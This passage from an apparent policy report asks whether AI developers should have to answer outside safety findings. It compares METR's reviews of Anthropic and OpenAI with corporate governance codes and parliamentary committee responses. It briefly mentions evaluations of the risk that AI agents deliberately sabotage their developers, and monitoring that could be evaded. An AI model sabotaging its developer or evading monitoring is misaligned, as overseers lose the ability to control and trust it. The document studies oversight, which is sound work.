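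METR recommended that readers use its review of the original version of each report. The main text of each later review makes Anthropic's report look better, but an appendix lists the issues that METR removed because of actual or expected revisions. Comparing the earlier and later reviews is the closest this record comes to a before-and-after measurement of what outside criticism changed.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

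Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains an early-warning threshold for faster AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It was less sure in private, where the version METR read had a central estimate just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded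 two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little indication that Anthropic's estimate was so close to two.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In a longer companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Brinsa, METR's staff would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3 rather than 2, and they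 attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI.

Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The order of events makes it tempting to credit METR.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic says publicly that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR examines Anthropic's internal data and interviews its staff |
| 2 November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
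| 5 November | METR publishes both documents |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |
| 4 December | Anthropic tells a Commons committee that it broadly agrees with METR's acceleration report |

Anthropic first warned investors in a filing three days before METR published. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, Anthropic based the warning on internal estimates and its expectations for future models. METR could still have influenced the warning. Anthropic had the right to check METR's text for confidential material before publication, so its staff had very likely seen the conclusions by 2 November. METR's questions over the previous eleven weeks may also have helped the company improve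 its own analysis.

There are two other good explanations. First, Anthropic's published estimates were already rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the company had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks before, and traces a later estimate of about 1.7. The estimate would probably have reached two without outside help. Second, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors about something important can face lawsuits. METR's report may have mattered mainly because it made "may imminently" harder to defend in a prospectus. If so, Anthropic responded to METR's evidence because of pressure from securities law, and the report might have had less effect on a company that was not selling shares.

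The timing fits all of these accounts. Dated drafts of Anthropic's determination, or a statement from METR about when it first told the company its view, could help distinguish between them. But the sequence of events rules out that Anthropic first learned of the issue from METR's publication.

Anthropic conceded in its filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based that decision on how fast it was progressing and on the models it expected to build, not on what its existing models had shown (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Because the threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, Anthropic could concede this without accepting that its July models might have crossed the threshold. METR's finding about July was still unresolved. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to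 have crossed the threshold already.

### The letter to the Commons committee

In a letter of 27 November, the MP Liam Byrne questioned Anthropic about METR's acceleration report. Byrne chairs the Commons committee that covers business, innovation, science and trade. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied within a week. She repeated METR's main conclusions, including that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and wrote, "We broadly agree with the report's conclusions."

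The committee had also asked why Anthropic removed parts of the report. White said that the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and she declined to give the committee the unredacted version. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

This exchange is the closest public example of comply-or-explain in the record. An outside body asked about a named report, and a named executive accepted the report's main finding, refused a request and explained why, all in about a page. Byrne, the committee chair, sent one letter to get this answer, and he could have said so publicly if Anthropic had ignored it. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access is less able to publicize being ignored.

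But agreeing required little of Anthropic. METR's main conclusion concerned the pace of research and did not oblige the company to slow down. Anthropic's leaders had also been saying similar things for months, and White pointed out that Dario Amodei had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". In her letter, she mentions voluntary steps that Anthropic has begun to take, but she does not tie any of them to METR's report or mention METR's separate finding about the July models.

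The finding also had not led to a new safety policy by early December. In the filing of 2 November, Anthropic said it was considering changes to keep humans in control of AI development. On 2 December, it still listed the version that took effect on 8 July as its current policy (Anthropic, 2026). A month is not long to rewrite such a policy, so this is weak evidence of inaction. But White's letter would satisfy a duty that required only an answer to the finding. To learn what Anthropic will do about the finding, an evaluator would have to attach a recommendation.

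### Recommendations nobody asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hear from the reviewers in all these cases. Outsiders who send recommendations uninvited may have much less success. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommended safeguards for businesses that build products on other companies' AI models. These included a way for users to report problems, tools for filtering harmful content, standard transparency reports and better documentation. Six months later, it reviewed the public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta and found that none of them had made the recommended changes, according to its announcement, *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says*. The announcement mentions no reply from any of the companies.

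OpenAI carried out about half of METR's recommendations, while six companies carried out none of the Center for American Progress's. Comparing the two results is unfair because METR proposed changes to one experiment that would take less than three weeks, while the Center wanted permanent changes to how whole companies treat their business customers. The Center also used public documents to judge whether companies had followed its recommendations, so it would have missed anything they did internally. The developers may also have thought the proposals were bad.

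Even so, the contrast suggests that a duty covering only evaluators a developer has invited would apply where developers already tend to answer and miss the cases where they can most easily say nothing. A duty covering every think tank and blogger would be too broad, because developers would have to write hundreds of replies to proposals of very uneven quality.

### Who is missing from the record

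An industry-wide acceptance rate can't be calculated from these cases, because most of the evidence comes from two developers and one evaluator, and both developers had chosen to give METR access. A developer that expected an embarrassing review could decline to host one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report came out (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

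Even when a developer takes part in outside testing, its answers to the findings may stay private. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their internal models to assess the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the company. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, says that METR wrote a private report for each company as well as a public one. The public report would look much the same whether a company had fixed everything METR found or nothing.

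Repeated work with the same companies may also make evaluators more lenient. METR wants to be invited back, which gives it a reason to recommend what a developer is likely to accept and to grade the results generously. Its generous marking of the OpenAI plots would be consistent with this, but METR also told Anthropic that the company's evidence on automated research was inadequate, which an evaluator that only wanted to please would not have done. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review and did not, though outsiders might never learn of a veto if a developer used one.

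These forms of selection probably make developers look more responsive than they are. But some selection works in the other direction, because the problems fixed most quickly may never reach a published list. An evaluator that mentions a bug informally and sees it fixed the same day has little reason to write a formal recommendation. METR removed at least one objection from its review of the sabotage report because Anthropic had answered it in correspondence and then added the missing information to its own text. Outsiders can see this correction because METR listed the removed issues in an appendix, which a less careful evaluator might not have done.

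## Corporate governance codes and explaining to investors

AI developers have published only a few responses to external safety findings, most of them recent. Listed companies have been explaining why they depart from governance codes for more than thirty years, and researchers have read thousands of these explanations.

A code sets a default, for example that a company's chair should be independent when appointed. British listing rules still require a company that departs from the default to say so and give its reasons, according to *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, by the law firm HSF Kramer. Shareholders then judge the reasons, and if they are unconvinced they can vote against the directors or sell their shares. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the British code, has rejected having regulators check explanations and prefers to rely on shareholders, according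 to *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015). A company therefore faces no consequences for a bad explanation if its shareholders don't check it.

### Compliance over time

Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), checked 245 companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large companies on the London Stock Exchange, against eight provisions of the code from the end of 1998 to mid-2004. Shrives and Brennan later counted departures from the whole code in the first year after each of its 2003 and 2010 revisions. The FRC now counts departures each year in a sample of 100 companies, most recently in its *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024), *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) and *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026).

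| Year | Companies departing from at least one provision | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Over 90% | Faure-Grimaud and colleagues |
| 2004 | 44% | Faure-Grimaud and colleagues |
| 2004/5 | 75% | Shrives and Brennan |
| 2011/12 | 47% | Shrives and Brennan |
| 2021 | 64% | FRC |
| 2022 | 73% | FRC |
| 2023 | 63% | FRC |
| 2024 | 28% | FRC |
| 2025 | 25% | FRC |
| 2026 | 39% | FRC |

Part of the jump from 44% to 75% comes from counting more provisions, but the 2003 revision had also made the code stricter, especially about independent directors. Something similar happened after 2018, when the code added a provision that executives' pension contributions should be in line with the workforce's. Many companies could not comply at once because of existing contracts. The FRC attributes the sharp fall in departures in 2024 mainly to companies moving off those contracts. A high compliance rate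 may therefore show only that nobody has tightened the code lately, and a developer's acceptance rate would likewise depend on how much its evaluators ask for.

The latest figure, a rise to 39 companies, is harder to interpret because 2026 was the first year in which the FRC reviewed reports against a new edition of the code. The FRC also looked more closely at small companies, which depart from the code slightly more often. It presents the rise as active use of the code's flexibility. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence and length of service, and annual reviews of the board's performance.

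The code probably caused some of the long-run rise in compliance. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found the largest gains on two provisions that went beyond the Cadbury code. The share of companies limiting directors' notice periods to a year rose from 35% to 80%, and the share naming a senior independent director rose from 57% to 92%. Compliance on audit committees, where the new code added little, barely changed. This pattern is consistent with companies responding to the code and not just becoming better run. However, compliance with the other six provisions already averaged about 87% in 1998, so it had less room to rise.

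Full compliance is much rarer in Canada, whose code lists 47 recommended practices. Luo and Salterio (2014), in *Governance Quality in a “Comply or Explain” Governance Disclosure Regime*, found that fewer than 7% of companies adopted all of them, although about 45% adopted between 42 and 46. The practice adopted least often, and explained most often, was having an independent chair. German companies also comply with most of their code. A study of 408 of them, cited by Rose (2016) in *Firm Performance and Comply or Explain Disclosure in Corporate Governance*, found an average of 5.8 explained departures from 62 recommendations. Rose also cites evidence that compliance in Portugal increased between 1998 and 2001.

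### Departures that companies do not admit

These rates rely on companies to report their own departures from the code. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) described many companies' lack of openness about their compliance as one of its most concerning findings. Several had departed from the code without acknowledging it, including some that claimed to comply in full. One company failed to mention that its chair had been on the board for more than twenty years, although the code limits a chair to nine. The FRC's updated guidance, *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), again reported several false claims of full compliance.

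Shrives and Brennan found that no auditor in either of the two periods they studied raised a concern about a company's compliance with the code. Auditors had to review only nine provisions, and only to check whether the company disclosed its departures, not whether its reasons were good. In 2004/5, the auditors of six companies mistakenly referred to the seven provisions they would have reviewed under the previous edition of the code.

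An AI developer could not hide a written finding in this way, but it could still falsely claim to have carried out a recommendation. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had replied on time would miss the false claim.

### The quality of explanations

The companies that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues studied departed from a provision 1,576 times, counting a continuing departure again each year. In 17% of these cases the company gave no explanation, which broke the rule. In most of the others it gave a general explanation that identified nothing particular about the company. Reuters, for instance, had not named a senior independent director because it considered the appointment "to be unnecessary at present". GlaxoSmithKline gave a much better explanation of why its executives had notice periods longer than a year, describing the restrictions in their contracts, the need to protect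 its intellectual property and the guidance it had considered.

Companies that departed from the code tended to repeat the same poor explanation every year until they switched to compliance. If they had been using the rule's flexibility as intended, to suit their circumstances, their reasons would have changed as those circumstances did.

The explanations were worst for a few provisions, such as the one that at least a third of directors should be non-executives. More than 95% of companies complied with it by 2004, and those that did not were among the least likely to say why. According to Rose, *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), the published version of the study, compared how often companies gave specific reasons for departing from each provision with how often they gave none. Where specific reasons are scarce, flexibility is probably worth little,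 and the 2005 version suggested that regulators could have made such provisions compulsory. The same comparison would suit AI. If developers kept declining one kind of recommendation without ever giving a decent reason, a regulator would have grounds for turning it into a rule.

Shrives and Brennan measured quality in more detail. They read 646 explanations from FTSE 350 companies and assessed them on seven characteristics.

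| Characteristic | Measure | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Companies explaining at the start of the governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Comprehensiveness | Companies naming each provision beside its explanation | 36% | 58% |
| Originality | Text shared with other companies | Mostly the code's own wording | Not reported separately |
| Length | Average number of words | 74 | 87 |
| Complexity | Average readability score (standard English is 60 or more) | 22.7 | 23.3 |
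| Specificity | Explanations giving reasons specific to the company | 45% | 40% |
| Attestation | Auditors raising a concern | None | None |

Explanations became longer and easier to find, but on average no more specific. The share of explanations that were specific rose from 39% to 51% among the hundred largest companies and fell from 47% to 35% among the next 250. Shrives and Brennan suggest that the largest companies took more care because more people were watching them.

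A plagiarism check of the explanations from 32 companies that had one person as both chair and chief executive found that 12 partly matched other companies' text, mainly because both repeated the governance code's wording. More than a third matched student essays, presumably because the students had quoted the companies.

Dutch evidence also suggests that the quality of explanations depends on their audience. Shrives and Brennan summarize a study by Hooghiemstra (2012), who scored 331 annual observations of listed Dutch companies from 2005 to 2009. A missing explanation earned 1 point, a generic explanation 2 and a company-specific explanation 4. Companies scored lower if they had weaker boards, fewer analysts following them, more dispersed ownership or more debt. This gives some reason to worry about the quality of AI developers' answers when few qualified people would read them, although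 the study does not show that adding analysts would improve a company's explanations.

A company may refuse to follow a provision on principle because it thinks the provision is bad advice for anyone, which is different from giving a low-quality explanation. According to Rose, one study of German companies found that a significant number of departures from the code had either no justification or a principled objection. A developer could similarly object to an evaluator's whole method. Under a grading scheme that gave credit only for company-specific reasons, that objection would score poorly even if the developer was right.

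The share of explanations rated as good also depends on who rates them. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012) cites a survey by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton, in which two thirds of the FTSE 350 companies that departed from the code explained themselves in meaningful detail. Shrives and Brennan found specific reasons in only 40% of explanations from about the same time. When the FRC examined 74 departures in 2020, it considered only four of the explanations high quality.

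The FRC had asked companies to explain in plain language the background, a convincing rationale for the alternative arrangement, any risks and what the company was doing about them, and a date for returning to compliance if there was one. It held up Rolls-Royce as a model. The company had appointed a head of its pay committee a few months before she met the code's requirement of a year's service, and its explanation listed the meetings she had attended and her earlier experience in human resources. Many other companies justified keeping a long-serving chair by citing their "experience or knowledge", which the FRC pointed out one would expect of any board member.

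Most of this standard would also apply to a developer that declines a recommendation. The part about risks matters most, because a developer can explain well why a repair is expensive but leave out what might happen without it.

### What investors do with the reasons

MacNeil and Li (2006), in *“Comply or Explain”*, studied companies that repeatedly departed from the code and asked whether a good share price helped to excuse them. According to Shrives and Brennan, the study found that investors used share price performance as a proxy when evaluating departures, so a profitable company could apparently keep its arrangements even if its reasons were weak. The study covered only 18 companies and did not analyse their explanations systematically, so it is suggestive at best. But if investors in AI companies behave the same way, they will forgive a developer for ignoring a safety finding as long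 as its products sell.

Shareholders might not bother to read companies' explanations because a shareholder who challenges a board, as Rose points out, bears all of the cost and shares the gain with everyone else. An investor with 1% of a company gets 1% of the benefit of better governance. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues concluded that shareholders seemed indifferent to the quality of explanations.

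Companies have told the FRC that explaining a departure from the code leads investors to vote against them at the annual meeting, and some investors and their voting advisers have policies that simply follow the code. In March 2026 the FRC (2026) acknowledged that investors, advisers and companies had come to view departures with suspicion. Companies therefore declared full compliance even where another arrangement would have served their shareholders better.

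Investors who forgive any departure from the code by a profitable company do not need to read the explanation, and neither do investors who punish every departure. This is a serious problem for a duty to answer safety findings, because the model of the developer's choice rests on the assumption that a weak rejection is more likely to bring punishment than a sound one. If the audience reacts only to whether a recommendation was rejected, and not to the reasons given, a developer has no reason to write a careful rejection and some reason to accept bad recommendations.

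Defenders of the codes can reply that the aim was to get companies to comply, so if the great majority now do, it matters little that nobody reads the explanations from the rest. Cadbury's committee wanted different people as chair and chief executive, and Shrives and Brennan found only 15 departures from that provision among 269 companies in 2011/12. On this view, the right to explain gave companies time to adjust and exempted a few unusual cases.

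That defence is fair for the provision on chairs and chief executives, but weaker for the system as a whole. The FRC rejects it, saying that an explanation is evidence of better governance than box-ticking compliance. Shrives and Brennan warn that companies under pressure to comply may only claim to do so. Cheffins and Reddy (2022), in *Thirty Years and Done*, agree that the original code revolutionized British governance, but they would now abolish both the code and comply or explain, partly because companies are increasingly expected to comply. The defence also works only if the default suits almost everyone, and nobody can assume that of one evaluator's recommendation about one model.

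### Whether flexibility improves results

If companies use their freedom well, those that depart from a code for good reasons should do at least as well as those that follow it. Luo and Salterio tested this in Canada by scoring companies on each of the 47 practices. A company got no points for silence or an unexplained departure, one for adopting the practice, and two for explaining an alternative that achieved the same purpose. Companies with higher scores had clearly higher market values relative to their assets, and slightly higher returns on shareholders' equity. The relationship weakened or disappeared when Luo and Salterio gave credit only for adopting the practices.

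British share returns give some support to this. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found no significant difference in returns between companies that complied with the code and those that did not. Among the companies that did not comply, however, returns differed significantly with the quality of their explanations. The explanations seem to have contained useful information that most shareholders ignored.

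Rose scored Danish companies on both compliance and explanation, and found that companies with higher scores were more profitable. This held for the recommendations on board composition and pay, but not for those on risk management and internal controls, which are the part of a governance code most like a safety finding. Poor risk management may do no visible damage for years, so profits in an ordinary period are a bad way to detect it.

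None of these studies shows that explaining well makes a company perform well. A capable board might both write better explanations and run a better business. Profitable companies can also afford more staff to write their annual reports, and may feel freer to be frank. One study that Rose reviews tried to address this by looking for instruments, which are factors that affect a company's governance but have no other connection to its performance. It used data on large companies in 14 European countries from 1999 to 2003. The positive relationship remained, but the study acknowledges that good instruments are hard to find, and its governance ratings came from a private consultancy.

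Better evidence would not settle whether comply-or-explain works for AI either, because these studies measure gains to shareholders. A company that quietly imposed a risk on the public could still do very well on that measure.

### Targets and quotas for women on boards

Efforts to put more women on company boards allow a more direct comparison between softer and binding rules, because governments have tried both and the results are easy to count. Norway's 2003 quota law required public limited companies to fill about 40% of board seats with women, and companies that failed to comply by 2008 faced dissolution. Women's share of the seats rose from about 6% in 2002 to about 40% in 2008.

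In 2011 a review commissioned by the British government and led by Lord Davies asked FTSE 100 companies to raise the share of women on their boards to 25% by 2015, with no penalty for missing the target. The share rose from 12.5% to 26% over that period and passed 40% in 2022. That year the financial regulator added a comply-or-explain rule, under which listed companies must say whether women hold at least 40% of their board seats and explain if they do not. Nasdaq had a comparable diversity rule in the United States until a federal appeals court struck it down in 2024.

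Norway therefore reached 40% women on boards in about half the time Britain took, from a lower starting point. Some Norwegian companies changed their legal form to avoid the quota, and a voluntary target gives companies no reason to do that. British companies faced the threat of stronger measures as well as embarrassment, because the Davies review had advised the government to keep that option open if progress was too slow. Because most of the British rise came before the 2022 rule, it is better evidence for the effect of publicity and the threat of legislation than for comply or explain itself.

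The comparison suggests that when the target is a single number outsiders can check, soft rules can change companies' behavior a lot, and binding rules do so faster. A few AI recommendations have such a target, such as keeping safety logs for a set number of months, but most do not. For example, a developer asked to make its monitoring harder to evade could report progress for years without anyone being able to measure it.

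### Who would punish an AI developer

Governance codes assume that a company has outside shareholders who can penalise its board. A privately held AI developer answers to founders, funds and corporate partners, most of whom invested for growth. A stock market listing does not always give outside shareholders power over the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders could not remove a director against his wishes, even over a very poor answer to a safety finding. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, so investors who dislike its answers can at least sell their shares.

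Investors may not want to challenge a developer that rejects a safety finding. Corporate governance codes rely on shareholders to protect their own interests, because shareholders lose money when a board is badly run. But much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. If a developer refuses an evaluator's recommendation to delay a release, its shareholders get the revenue from the earlier launch and bear only the risk of lawsuits, lost customers or regulation. Even an investor who read the developer's explanation carefully might well approve of the refusal.

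Business customers could be a more useful audience than investors, since a faulty model can damage their own operations. In the FRC's 2026 sample, 68 of the 100 companies considered AI within their risk frameworks. A bank that relies on a developer's agents has a reason to ask what the developer did about a gap in its monitoring, and it can switch to another developer. But the bank would care mostly about failures that affect banks, and it has little reason to press a developer about whether its models help people make biological weapons.

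## How governments answer parliamentary committees

A parliamentary committee is a more attentive audience than shareholders, who may never read companies' explanations. The committee wrote the recommendations, asked for the reply and can question the minister about it. In the British House of Commons, these committees consist mostly of backbench MPs from several parties and cannot order the government to do anything. A minister may reject every recommendation in a report, but MPs expect to hear why. Researchers have compared committees' recommendations with the government's replies and, in one large study, with what the government later did.

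### Deadlines in Britain, Canada and Australia

After taking evidence, a British committee publishes its report, and MPs expect the government to reply within two months. Either the committee publishes the reply as a special report or the government presents it to Parliament as a command paper, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to the decision made by the Home Affairs Committee*. A dissatisfied committee can write back or ask the minister to appear at another hearing.

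The two-month deadline for government replies is a convention. Cabinet Office guidance from March 1988, which the online archive hkintexts reproduces, traces it to a recommendation by the Procedure Committee. Under that guidance, a department that could not meet the deadline had to write to the committee within the two months to explain why, and reply within six months. The Leader of the House of Lords told peers in a debate that the deadline also appears in the Osmotherly rules, the government's guidance on dealing with committees (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 13th January 2015*, 2015).

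The Speaker cannot force a department to answer a committee's report. In June 2026 an MP complained that the health department was two months late in answering the Women and Equalities Committee's report on breast implants and harmful cosmetic procedures. The Deputy Speaker told her, "I have no power to compel the Department to produce a response", according to Westminster Brief's *Point of Order* (2026).

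Canada's deadline is binding, at least on paper. Standing Order 109, quoted on openparliament.ca, requires the government to give the House of Commons a "comprehensive response" within 120 days if the committee asks for one. No MP can propose that the House endorse the report until the government replies or the 120 days run out. This protects the government from an awkward vote, but the protection ends after 120 days even if it hasn't replied. The design is useful because nobody has to decide to punish a late reply.

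The Government of Canada's *Guidelines for Preparing Government Responses to Parliamentary Committee Reports* (2023) also warns departments that missing the deadline could lead to a charge of contempt of Parliament. In 1986, however, when an MP complained about a reply that was then about three weeks late, Speaker John Bosley ruled that the government had broken the rules but that the rules provided no remedy. The minister replied immediately afterwards, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Selected Decisions of Speaker John Bosley 1984*. A public ruling was enough to get a reply in this one case.

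The Canadian guidelines allow up to 60 of the 120 response days for drafting and the minister's approval, then 40 for a cabinet committee and the full cabinet. An AI developer has fewer people to consult. Anthropic sent METR a revised sabotage report in six days and answered a Commons committee within a week, so 60 days would probably be generous for any finding that doesn't require new experiments.

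In Canada, the government's duty to reply to House committees ends when Parliament is dissolved for an election. A duty on AI developers would need a rule for the similar case where a company withdraws the model a finding is about. The company should probably still have to answer, since its next model may have the same weakness.

Under a 1973 resolution, Australia's Senate expects the government to reply to its committees' reports within three months. Its President reports twice a year on which replies are outstanding, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Government responses outstanding to committee reports*. The government has six months to answer House and joint committees.

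### Late and evasive replies

Governments often miss these deadlines. In March 2022 Bernard Jenkin, chair of the Liaison Committee of Commons committee chairs, sent the government a list of 13 late replies. Three had arrived well after the deadline and ten had not arrived at all (Jenkin, 2022, *Timeliness of Government responses to Select Committee reports*). The missing replies included one on immigration and Scotland, due in September 2018, and one on the lessons of the coronavirus pandemic.

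Jenkin was listing the worst cases, but one department was consistently late. The Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities answered none of its committee's seven reports from the 2022–23 session within two months, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Levelling Up Committee calls for formal review over “egregiously overdue” responses*. The committee's chair, Clive Betts, said the committee had spent extra time and money chasing the department, often without success. Over the last Parliament, the department's replies were on average 5.8 months late, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter to the Secretary of State for Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2026). A developer that took that long to answer a finding might already have replaced the model.

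Late responses have continued under the present government. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords* (2026), the Leader of the Lords said that by March 2026 the government had missed the response deadline for 29 House of Lords committee reports since September 2024.

Australia's record looks worse. In *Question to the Prime Minister* (2026), Kate Chaney told Anthony Albanese in parliament that committees had produced 78 reports since his government took office in 2022, and that it had answered four within six months and had not answered 57. More than 80 Senate reports had passed their three-month deadline without a reply, according to David Pocock's *Government squanders Parliament's best work as committee reports pile up*. Chaney and Pocock are independents who campaign on the issue, but anyone can check such counts. The Senate President's regular reports have evidently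 not embarrassed the government enough to prevent the backlog. Independent MPs have since urged their committees to refer the matter to the Speaker, according to Chaney's *Lack of courage* (2026).

The record is much better in the Australian Capital Territory, which has a small legislature. Its standing orders give the government four months to reply, and the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Schedule of Government Responses to Committee reports in 11th Assembly* (2025) shows that all eight replies received by September 2025 were on time. The binding rule may have helped, but answering eight reports is also easier than answering dozens.

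A government can also meet the deadline without addressing the substance of the recommendations. Canada's guidelines let ministers answer each recommendation separately, answer them in groups by theme, or send a general letter. A participant in a committee discussion transcribed on openparliament.ca said the Speaker had never ruled on what a response must contain.

Britain's Lord Chancellor used this freedom when he responded to 43 recommendations from the Joint Committee on Human Rights about a review of the Human Rights Act. Three months after the deadline, he sent a two-page letter announcing a consultation. When the committee asked for a proper response, he said that the letter and the consultation document were sufficient. Jenkin recalled that an earlier committee of his had already sought a promise of a separate answer to each recommendation. A duty on AI developers would need to explicitly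 require a separate answer to each finding, or a developer could respond to a long list of findings with a statement that it takes safety seriously.

### Russell and Benton's study of seven committees

In *Selective Influence* (2011), Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of University College London's Constitution Unit studied seven Commons committees from 1997 to 2010 to test whether governments ignore most of what committees recommend. According to the Nuffield Foundation (2011), which funded the work, they estimated that committees across the Commons produced almost 1,500 reports in that period and addressed some 19,000 recommendations and conclusions to central government.

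Russell and Benton classified the recommendations in their sample by type, such as calls for legislation, money, research or the release of information, and by the size of the change requested, from little or none to large. They matched each recommendation with the government's reply, placed the reply on a scale from outright rejection to outright acceptance, and checked whether the government later did what the committee wanted. They also coded media coverage and interviewed 56 committee chairs, members, staff and civil servants.

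The government formally accepted 40% of the recommendations clearly aimed at it. It implemented about 44% of those whose outcome Russell and Benton could measure, according to *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament*, a later study that used their method. The government was more likely to accept recommendations to disclose information or issue guidance than other recommendations.

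About a third of the recommendations that called for significant policy change succeeded. Since around 40% of all recommendations asked for little or no change, the success rate for those was probably between 50% and 60%. Committees therefore did better with modest requests, but a third is a respectable result for substantial ones, given that committees have no power to give orders.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway. A department may accept and carry out a recommendation for something it already planned to do. Russell and Benton's rates measure how often governments did what committees asked, which is an upper limit on how often they did it because the committees asked.

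Russell and Benton also thought that recommendations might not be committees' main source of influence. In interviews, government insiders described asking "how would this look if exposed by the committee" and changing policy accordingly. Russell and Benton called this "generating fear". Officials do not know in advance which few decisions a committee will investigate each year, so the prospect of questions can improve decisions that no committee examines.

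The evidence that officials drop bad policies for fear of committee scrutiny is weaker than the evidence for the acceptance rate. It comes from people's accounts of their own motives, and some of them worked for committees and had reason to think that committees matter. Nobody can count the policies dropped this way. The same fear could also lead officials to keep awkward material out of documents. Still, the Institute for Government reached a compatible conclusion from more than forty interviews and a close study of the impact of three committees, and it advised committees to spend more time on "softer" sources of influence.

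If AI developers behave similarly, much of the benefit of a duty to answer would come before an evaluator had written anything, while staff were designing a test or a safeguard that they might later have to defend. But this depends on who chooses the questions. A department cannot limit what a committee investigates. OpenAI, however, told the reviewers of its gpt-oss models to recommend only work that would fit within 14 business days, so its staff had little reason to fear questions about anything that would take longer.

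### How acceptance rates mislead

The later study covered all 20 full inquiries that committees of both Houses held between 2005 and 2017 into how existing laws were working. It broke the inquiries' reports into 504 recommendations and graded each on a finer scale than Russell and Benton's.

| Action requested | Example | Accepted in full or part |
|---|---|---|
| None | Continue an existing policy | 64% |
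| Small | Release information or carry out a review | 53% |
| Lower medium | Change a practice or provide training | 44% |
| Middle medium | Change a policy or regulation | 27% |
| Upper medium | Repeal particular clauses of an Act | 17% |
| Large | Repeal an Act or pass a new one | 0% |

This is some of the best available support for the prediction that a duty to answer prompts easy fixes but not difficult ones. The grades describe what the committee asked for, so they measure difficulty independently of the reply, but only roughly. Repealing a law, for example, can cost little money but be very difficult politically. Only seven recommendations asked for a large action, and the grades cannot show whether the bolder recommendations were worse ideas.

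Overall, the government accepted 39% of the recommendations, almost the same share as in Russell and Benton's study. This similarity offers limited reassurance because the acceptance rate depends on what committees ask for. A committee that switched from requesting repeals to requesting reviews could expect its rate to rise from 17% to 53% without gaining any influence.

Clerks in the study said that committee members often settle for weaker wording in their recommendations so that the whole committee can agree, since unanimous reports carry more weight. They added that members sometimes consider what the government is likely to accept. The government was also more likely to reject recommendations from committees with an opposition chair, even after adjusting for how much the committees asked for. A developer might likewise dismiss a sound finding because it came from a known critic.

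Acceptance also overstates influence when a government accepts a recommendation and then does nothing. Beyond the Vote (2025) reports that the British government has acknowledged this often happens to inquiry recommendations and has set up an online database of its responses to them.

The rate can also be too low, because governments sometimes reject a recommendation and carry it out later, when a new minister arrives or the idea has become less embarrassing. The 1988 guidance allowed for this by asking departments to tell the committee about any acceptance or action after the formal reply, as hkintexts shows. The rate also excludes deterrence, because the committee has nothing to recommend when officials have already avoided a mistake.

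The study also found that 10% of recommendations received no response, even though the government had replied to every report. A duty to answer can prevent this failure more easily than the others, because anyone can check numbered replies against a numbered list of recommendations.

### Two refusals to the same committee

In October 2022, the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee reported on the work of the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections. The government's reply, which the committee published in January 2023, accepted none of the recommendations addressed to ministers. According to the committee's *Government response to Electoral Commission report published* (2023), these included a strategy for simplifying electoral law, a maximum fine of £500,000 or 4% of campaign spending for breaking campaign rules, and a separate category for digital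 campaigning in parties' spending returns.

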